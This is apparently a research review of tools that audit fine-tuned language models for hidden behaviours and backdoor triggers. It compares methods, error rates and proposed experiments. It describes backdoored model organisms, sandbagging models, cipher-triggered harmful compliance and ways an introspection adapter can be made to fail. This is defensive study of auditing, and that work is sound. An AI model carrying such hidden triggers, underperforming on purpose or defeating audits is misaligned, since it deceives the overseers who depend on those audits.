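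### Triggers with a meaning

Many conditions that worry auditors are situations in which a model might behave differently, such as when the user works for a certain company or when nobody appears to be monitoring it. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025) call these semantic backdoors and argue that they may be easier to reverse-engineer than arbitrary strings, because a model must recognise the concept before it can respond to it. Recognising it probably involves intermediate computations that a researcher can look for. The base model may already perform most of these computations, in which case fine-tuning only needs to connect them to a new response. With a random code, fine-tuning must also teach the model to detect the code.

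*LoRAcles* claims that its readers are the first tools with "non-trivial performance" at putting semantic triggers into words. The abstract gives no task, baseline or score. The project's model cards contain a few figures, including the 15.0% and 6.2% cited earlier, which readers trained on different numbers of adapters scored on 20 models with hidden triggers. Results from so few models, with no other tool tested alongside, can't show that these readers outperform other tools. Whether a score is non-trivial also depends on how many triggers are plausible. For example, naming the right trigger 10% of the time would be impressive with a thousand candidates, but guessing would do as well with ten.

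The claim to be first is also debatable, because Shenoy and colleagues had already trained introspection adapters to report semantic conditions. For example, their label for the model that adds errors when asked to fix spelling includes that condition. Some of their questions are specifically about unusual habits that the model displays only for certain types of prompts.

However, a verbalization rate scores each description as a whole, so it doesn't show how often an adapter gets the condition right. The Qwen3-14B adapter's 77.3% on held-out behaviours covers five categories of similar size, only one of which consists of backdoors. If the test set had the same proportions, an adapter could score almost 80% without describing any backdoor correctly. That is unlikely, but the possibility makes the average weak evidence about triggers. If *LoRAcles* scored the trigger separately, both groups'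 claims could be right.

An adapter can also report the correct condition by guessing. A model that adds spelling errors is quite likely to do so when someone asks about spelling, so an adapter that detected only the errors could infer the condition. Some reported conditions come from habit, like the mistaken passwords in the adapter's reports on the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging models. A fair test would pair triggers and behaviours at random, for example by having one model mention basketball whenever the user asks about gardening.

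### Why the cipher goes unnamed

The introspection adapter's reports on the cipher models describe compliance with harmful requests but never mention encryption. Shenoy and colleagues explain that the ciphers' names appeared only in the user's messages during fine-tuning. This kind of training teaches the model to produce the assistant's reply to a message but not to write the message itself, so the model learned to respond to a cipher's name without learning to say it.

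This reasonably explains the missing names, but it doesn't fully explain the missing cipher. The assistant's replies were themselves encrypted, and the model learned to write them from thousands of examples. An adapter wouldn't need to know the cipher's name to report that the model answers in coded text. The adapter may also have missed the cipher because none of its training labels involved encryption, so it had never learned to describe anything similar, and because the investigation questions were in plain text, to which these models respond normally.

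The same explanation fits the SEP codes, which also appear only in the user's message. It also fits the difficulty Swadha and colleagues had in recovering documents that were never themselves a training target.

There is some evidence that models can still reveal what users' messages contained. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, and that simple prompting can often extract whole examples, including the trigger, the prompt and the target output. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the hash analogy. If the models were trained to predict the prompts as well as the replies, the leaks are to be expected. If they were trained to predict only the replies, then a model can store a trigger in a form it can repeat without having been trained to produce it.

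### Meaning, entropy or training signal

Entropy (how many bits it takes to specify the trigger) seems the weakest of the three possible explanations in the case of the SEP codes. The adapters named most of the hidden topics correctly, and a topic takes more bits to specify than a code. Entropy may still matter for longer triggers, such as a random sentence.

The training signal seems the best explanation for self-describing adapters, because it accounts for both the codes and the cipher names. It also fits the label about spelling. Although a request to fix spelling comes from the user, the model replies with a corrected text, which reveals the request. A reply about basketball contains no clue to the code 432. Meaning probably helps too, partly because a meaningful condition tends to affect the content of the reply, so its effects become part of what the model learns to write. The two explanations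 are therefore hard to separate in the existing experiments.

An experiment could separate the effects of the trigger and the training signal by varying them independently. Researchers could fine-tune several thousand models, each with a randomly chosen topic. Half would have a trigger from a list of 1,000 common words and half a three-digit code, so both kinds take the same number of bits to specify. Within each half, some models would learn only from the assistant's replies and the rest from the entire conversation, including the user's message. Researchers would then train a separate self-describing adapter to name the triggers in each of the four groups.

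If meaning matters most, the adapters should name words much more often than codes, whichever text the models learned from. If the training signal matters most, training the models on the entire conversation should help the adapters name both. Repeating the experiment with only ten possible triggers of each kind, and comparing the results with guessing, would test whether entropy matters. Running a weight reader on the same models would show whether direct access to A helps.

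The two kinds of trigger would have to work equally well in the fine-tuned models, or a difference in scores might only reflect weaker training. This seems achievable, because in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, adapters with common-word triggers fired on 97.7% of new trigger prompts and those with numeric codes on 95.3%. The experiment would also need a control used in that study, which scored each reading against the trigger or behaviour of a different adapter. At most 2% of readings matched by accident.

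In 2026, Boëlle and colleagues used Goel and colleagues' hidden-topic models again, but they too asked only for the topic, not the trigger. Their blending of models might make the trigger harder to name, because a blend of two such models has two trigger codes, each tied to its own topic.

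## False reports and whether descriptions come from the weights

An adapter can describe a behaviour correctly but give a made-up trigger for it. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) saw this frequently in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. In their example, a report correctly describes a habit but wrongly gives a Spanish greeting from the user as its trigger. An auditor who tried a Spanish greeting would see nothing unusual and might discard the correct description.

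Other reports are entirely false, so an auditor needs to know how often a meta-model describes nonexistent behaviours and whether its correct descriptions come from the weights.

### Plausible descriptions without reading

Training teaches a meta-model which behaviours are common and how people describe them, so it can always fall back on a familiar description. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their introspection adapters tend to report behaviours from the training set even on models that lack them. The problem is especially pronounced when the adapter is attached to the base model alone, where ΔW is zero and nothing in the report can come from a weight difference. Shenoy and colleagues suggest better preference training, calibration, or some way for the adapter to abstain.

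The other source is general knowledge. Suppose that a *LoRAcle* detects only that an adapter has something to do with asthma. Its base model has learned that advice on asthma usually covers inhalers, so the *LoRAcle* can correctly mention inhaler technique without having found it in the weights. For the asthma adapter described earlier, mentioning the advice to mop floors instead of sweeping them would be better evidence that the description came from the weights, because that advice is harder to guess.

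### Base rates

False reports are most harmful when few models have hidden behaviours. In an example with invented numbers, an auditor screens 1,000 fine-tuned models, 10 of which have a hidden behaviour. The meta-model correctly describes the behaviour of 8 of the 10, but it also reports a nonexistent behaviour for 297 (30%) of the other 990. Only 8 of these 305 reports, or 2.6%, are true.

If p is the share of models with a hidden behaviour, t the share of those that the meta-model describes correctly, and f the share of clean models that get a false report, then

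share of reports that are true = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With t fixed at 80%, the result depends heavily on the other two:

| Models with a hidden behaviour (p) | False-report rate (f) | True reports per 1,000 models | False reports per 1,000 models | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 400 | 150 | 73% |
| 1% | 30% | 8 | 297 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 1% | 8 | 10 | 45% |

In AuditBench, every model has a hidden behaviour, so p is 1 and the formula gives 100% whatever f is. A tool could therefore score highly on AuditBench and still be useless for screening a public model site.

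A second check can help filter out false reports. If it confirmed 90% of the true reports and 5% of the false ones, about 7 true and 15 false reports would remain, so about a third would be true. But the check has to make different mistakes from the adapter. Asking the adapter again won't help if it produces the same sort of false report each time, and testing the model in conversation won't confirm a behaviour that needs an unknown trigger.

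### An independent test of introspection adapters

In July 2026, Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the introspection adapter that Shenoy and colleagues had released for Qwen3-14B. They applied it to seven fine-tuned models with hidden behaviours and to a control trained only on ordinary human-written replies. They asked each model 100 general questions about its behaviour, five times each, and a language model judged the answers. The hit rate is the share of questions with at least one right answer out of five.

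| Model | What it learned | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| French insertion | To add French phrases when the prompt contains some French | 1.00 |
| Command line | To answer in the form of a terminal session when the prompt includes a personal aside | 1.00 |
| Malicious fish | To slip poison into fish recipes, which spread to harmful advice in other conversations about the sea | 0.37 |
| Control | To give slightly more thorough answers | 0.36 |
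| German cities | To name former German cities, which spread to German nationalism and Nazi-era history | 0.33 |
| Obvious lies | To answer trivia questions falsely, which spread to other questions | 0.08 |
| Cooperative phrasing | To turn word-counting tasks into requests for cooperation | near 0 |
| French switching | To reply entirely in French after a rare string of characters | 0.00 |

The two French models have very similar behaviours but opposite results, so an auditor would have trouble predicting when the adapter will work. When it fails, it still reports a behaviour. For French switching and cooperative phrasing, at least 99% of its answers confidently described some other distinctive behaviour.

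Even the perfect scores for French insertion and the command line may be for behaviours that the adapter had learned to report during training. Both behaviours, along with cooperative phrasing, come from the models that Shenoy and colleagues released. When Kutsyk and Zieliński reran the default split in the released training script, it put the French insertion and command line datasets in the adapter's training set. They couldn't confirm that the released adapter used those defaults.

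The result for French insertion also depended on the fine-tuning recipe. With Shenoy and colleagues' settings (rank 16, a scaling constant α of 32, all layers), a newly trained model again gave a hit rate of 1.00. With rank 64, an α of 256 and the last nine layers left out, the rate fell to 0.10, although the training data was the same. Restoring the missing layers didn't help (0.04), so the cause must be the rank, the scaling constant or both.

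Boëlle and colleagues found that a mismatch in rank hardly mattered on ordinary language tasks, so the scaling constant is the more likely cause, though nobody has tested it separately. The recipe had no consistent effect on other behaviours. Switching to Shenoy and colleagues' settings raised the hit rate for obvious lies from 0.08 to 0.16 but lowered it for German cities from 0.33 to 0.00. For French switching, the hit rate with those settings was only 0.13, compared with 0.27 for the same model with no adapter.

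These failures were unintentional, but researchers reported in May 2026 that someone who controls the weights under audit can also make an introspection adapter fail deliberately.

### An adapter trained on the model's own data

Kutsyk and Zieliński propose an alternative, the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR). SAR trains a new adapter for each model under audit, using that model's own fine-tuning data, so it doesn't rely on transferring a skill learned from many other fine-tuned models.

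The method assumes that fine-tuning stores the behaviour as a direction in the model's activations. To find this direction, the program runs the fine-tuned model on up to 500 of its training prompts and on the same number of ordinary prompts. It records the activation at the end of each prompt, just before the reply begins, and subtracts the ordinary average from the training average. This gives a behaviour direction v for each of eight layers. The adapter then learns to keep v active while the model answers questions about itself. Its loss has three terms:

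loss = L_CE + L_A + 10 L_S

L_A is the average over the eight layers of

max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v))

where h is the activation during the answer and the cosine measures how closely it points along v. For example, let v = (1, 0). An activation of (0, 5) is perpendicular to v and has a cosine of 0, so the penalty is 0.2. An activation of (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 and incurs no penalty.

Pushing the model towards its behaviour may make it perform the behaviour instead of describing it, for instance by replying in French. To discourage this, L_S penalises the model when cos(h, s) falls below a threshold, where s is a second direction that separates plain English descriptions of a trait from responses that act it out. The researchers computed s from 168 pairs of responses with the same content.

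L_CE is ordinary next-word training on 37 general questions, each paired with the opening of an answer, such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that, in some replies, I". None of them mentions a particular behaviour or trigger.

On the French-switching model, all three terms were necessary. With all three, 16.6% of answers at a fixed point in training correctly described the habit in English. This fell to 4.8% without L_A and 5.2% without L_S. Without L_CE, 498 of the 500 answers were in French. When the researchers rotated v to an unrelated orientation, keeping its length in each layer and the angles between layers, no answers were correct. The reports therefore depend on the particular direction of v and not just on disturbing the activations.

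v comes from the training prompts, but the program records each activation before the reply, so the training replies can affect v only through what the model learned from them. French insertion is a partial exception because its prompts contain French. Adapters trained on successive checkpoints of a French-switching model give stronger evidence that SAR does more than summarise the training data. The data was the same for each checkpoint, but the hit rate stayed at or below 0.08 until the model had largely learned to switch languages, then rose above 0.50.

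SAR averaged a hit rate of 0.66 across the eight models when scored by the language-model judge, compared with 0.39 for the introspection adapter. Kutsyk and Zieliński then had four people, one of them the first author, and two language models check samples of the judge's decisions. These raters were much stricter than the judge. After correction for their votes, SAR had the higher share of correct answers on five of the seven hidden behaviours, but the introspection adapter remained far ahead on the command line (75% compared with 17%) and French insertion (100% compared with 30%). The individual figures are rough because the corrections rest on about seven answers for each combination of model, method and verdict.

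The claim that SAR detects every behaviour is doubtful for cooperative phrasing. Raters agreed with the judge in only 3 of their 29 votes on answers it had accepted, and the corrected share of correct answers is 9%.

SAR also produces fewer false reports, though still many. The judge classified 59% of the introspection adapter's answers as invented behaviours, compared with 29% of SAR's. With the raters' corrections, the figures are 59% and 35%. Counting only the three volunteers, they are 51% and 40%.

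The results on the control model don't establish how SAR behaves when there is nothing to find. SAR's hit rate on that model was 0.72, but a hit meant claiming to give unusually thorough answers, and the model made that claim for 55% of questions even without an adapter. Every opening in SAR's training bank is also worded as if the model has some peculiarity to report. Chen and colleagues' Reader was at least trained on some examples with nothing to report.

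SAR needs the fine-tuning data, or data like it, and a new adapter for every model, which is its main drawback. Few models on Hugging Face have declared training data, so SAR is better suited to a developer checking their own model than to someone who has downloaded someone else's. Since a developer could also read the data, SAR is most useful when a model has generalised beyond its examples. On obvious lies, the judge counted 420 of SAR's 500 answers as describing the general tendency to say false things, while the introspection adapter gave no such answers. The raters accepted about 30% of the sampled answers that the judge had put in this class, which would leave between 110 and 150 of the 420. This is still useful because the training examples contain only trivia.

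### Giving the reader the wrong weights

Researchers can check whether a weight reader's descriptions come from the weights by giving it the wrong weights, as Chen and colleagues and Swadha and colleagues did. If its predictions of the reference answer don't get worse, the reader was not using the weights.

The model card of the *LoRAcle* for Qwen3-Coder-30B reports two versions of this test on 181 held-out adapters. The figures are the average loss per token of the reference answer, so lower is better.

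| Input to the reader | Loss |
|---|---|
| The adapter's own direction tokens | 1.80 |
| Random noise | 2.49 |
| Another adapter's direction tokens | 2.68 |

A difference of 0.69 between the first two rows means the right weights make each token of the answer about twice as probable, on average, as noise does. Another adapter's tokens are worse than noise, which suggests that the reader bases its answer on whatever subject those tokens encode. This is a better pattern than the one Chen and colleagues found for their Reader, where even the wrong update helped.

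The noise comparison may overstate how much the reader gets from the weights, since the reader never encountered noise in training and might respond badly to it. The comparison with another adapter avoids this problem because both inputs are real, but it is fairly easy to pass. Most pairs of adapters in the collection probably concern different subjects, so a reader that recognised only the subject would still assign higher probability to many words of the right answer. A harder version would swap two adapters trained on different pages about asthma. If the loss hardly changed, the reader would be getting the subject from the weights and the details from general knowledge. According to the card, the reader sometimes attaches the wrong name to the right event, which suggests that a good part of the gap in loss might disappear in this harder test.

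As with Chen and colleagues' Reader, a lower loss doesn't guarantee that the reader will write a correct report.

### A general-purpose model given raw weights

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, November 2026) examined how well a language model reads weights without special training. Other researchers had reported that GPT-6 Astra could look at the weights of a small game-playing network and name the game. Ahmed tested Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Each prompt contained all of a classifier's weights as text, and the model could not run code or the classifier.

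With about 90% confidence, it identified two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Part of its evidence was real. Outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 in these networks stand for vehicles and the other six for animals, and the signs of the weights in the last layer separate the two groups.

To find out where the class names came from, Ahmed renumbered the network's outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7, which changes only the order of its answers. The model correctly grouped these four outputs, using information from the weights. But it named the outputs from memory, in the usual CIFAR-10 order. As a result, it mistook automobiles and trucks for deer and horses, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong.

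Less famous datasets produced similar mistakes. The meta-model identified all three networks trained on photographs of fast food as CIFAR-10 networks. It described a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy as sorting photographs of animals. It had correctly found a feature that responded to green and favoured output 4, but it concluded that output 4 meant "frog" when it meant trees. Even when Ahmed scrambled the values within each weight matrix, which reduced the network's accuracy to chance, the meta-model's best guess was still CIFAR-10, though its confidence dropped to 45%.

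Ahmed ran most conditions only once, and tracing 125,000 weights through a network by hand may be infeasible for any reader. Ahmed also points out that the results are little evidence of how capable trained readers such as LoRAcles are. But they show that part of a description can come from the weights while the rest comes from what the reader expects, and that a test on familiar material won't separate the two. The renumbering test would adapt well to fine-tuned models. For example, researchers could train a model to give medical advice in the style of a sports commentator, then check whether the reader reports the odd combination or replaces it with a more usual one.

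### Weights or activations

Swapping the weights can show that a description depends on the weight difference, but for a self-describing adapter there is a further question of how. Goel and colleagues left open whether their adapters mainly interpret weights or activations. The distinction is a little slippery because the weight difference can affect the answer only by changing activations. It becomes clearer with a small example. Take the update

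ΔW = [0, 1; 0, 0]

If the question produces the input x = (1, 0), then ΔWx = (0, 0), so an adapter that only interprets the activations already present cannot detect the update. An adapter could instead probe the weights by shifting the input to (1, 0.5) in an earlier layer. ΔWx would then be (0.5, 0), which reveals something about the update that the question alone did not.

The published results are consistent with descriptions coming from either the weights or the activations. Shenoy and colleagues added the same vector b to every model. This does not favour activations, even though b contains no information about any particular model. A later weight update ΔW turns x + b into ΔWx + ΔWb, and ΔWb differs from model to model, so even a fixed vector can act as a probe.

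One could test this on Goel and colleagues' topic models. With no adapter attached, one would record their activations on the fixed question, then train a separate model to name the topic from them. If that model did as well as the adapter, the traces already in the activations would be enough to identify the topic. If it did much worse, the adapter would have to be bringing out more than those traces.

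Minder and colleagues give a reason to expect fine-tuning to leave strong traces. They subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the results. They then added this average to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model tuned on risky financial advice began promoting high-growth stocks. An agent with access to such outputs was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only prompt the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The tests covered 33 model organisms, including models with false facts, models tuned on harmful advice and "taboo" models.

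None of this required a trained meta-model. High scores on narrow model organisms may therefore come partly from this trace. Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting to a concept shared by all the training examples. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed it, though the model sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well. Researchers could test whether self-describing adapters depend on the trace by training each model organism with and without the extra text, confirming that both versions have the behaviour, and comparing the verbalization rates.

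If the adapters do interpret activations, they may share a weakness of other systems that put activations into words. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two of these systems in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* In each, a second language model received activations from the first and answered a question about them, such as which currency is used in the country the first model had been reading about. As a baseline, the researchers gave the second model the original text instead of the activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline was right 64% of the time, the same as the better of the two methods. With Ministral-8B, the baseline scored 68% and the better method 61%.

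Those benchmarks therefore couldn't show that the activations had provided any information about the first model beyond what was in its input. In a further experiment by Li and colleagues, the second model had knowledge that the first lacked, and its answers tended to come from its own knowledge.

Model organisms should have behaviours that nobody could infer from the question or from knowledge of the world, such as stating a false fact. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model that the capital of Latvia is Paris. A LoRAcle that reports Paris must have found the false fact in the weights, while one that describes the update as being about Latvia's capital, Riga, has found the subject but filled in the answer itself.
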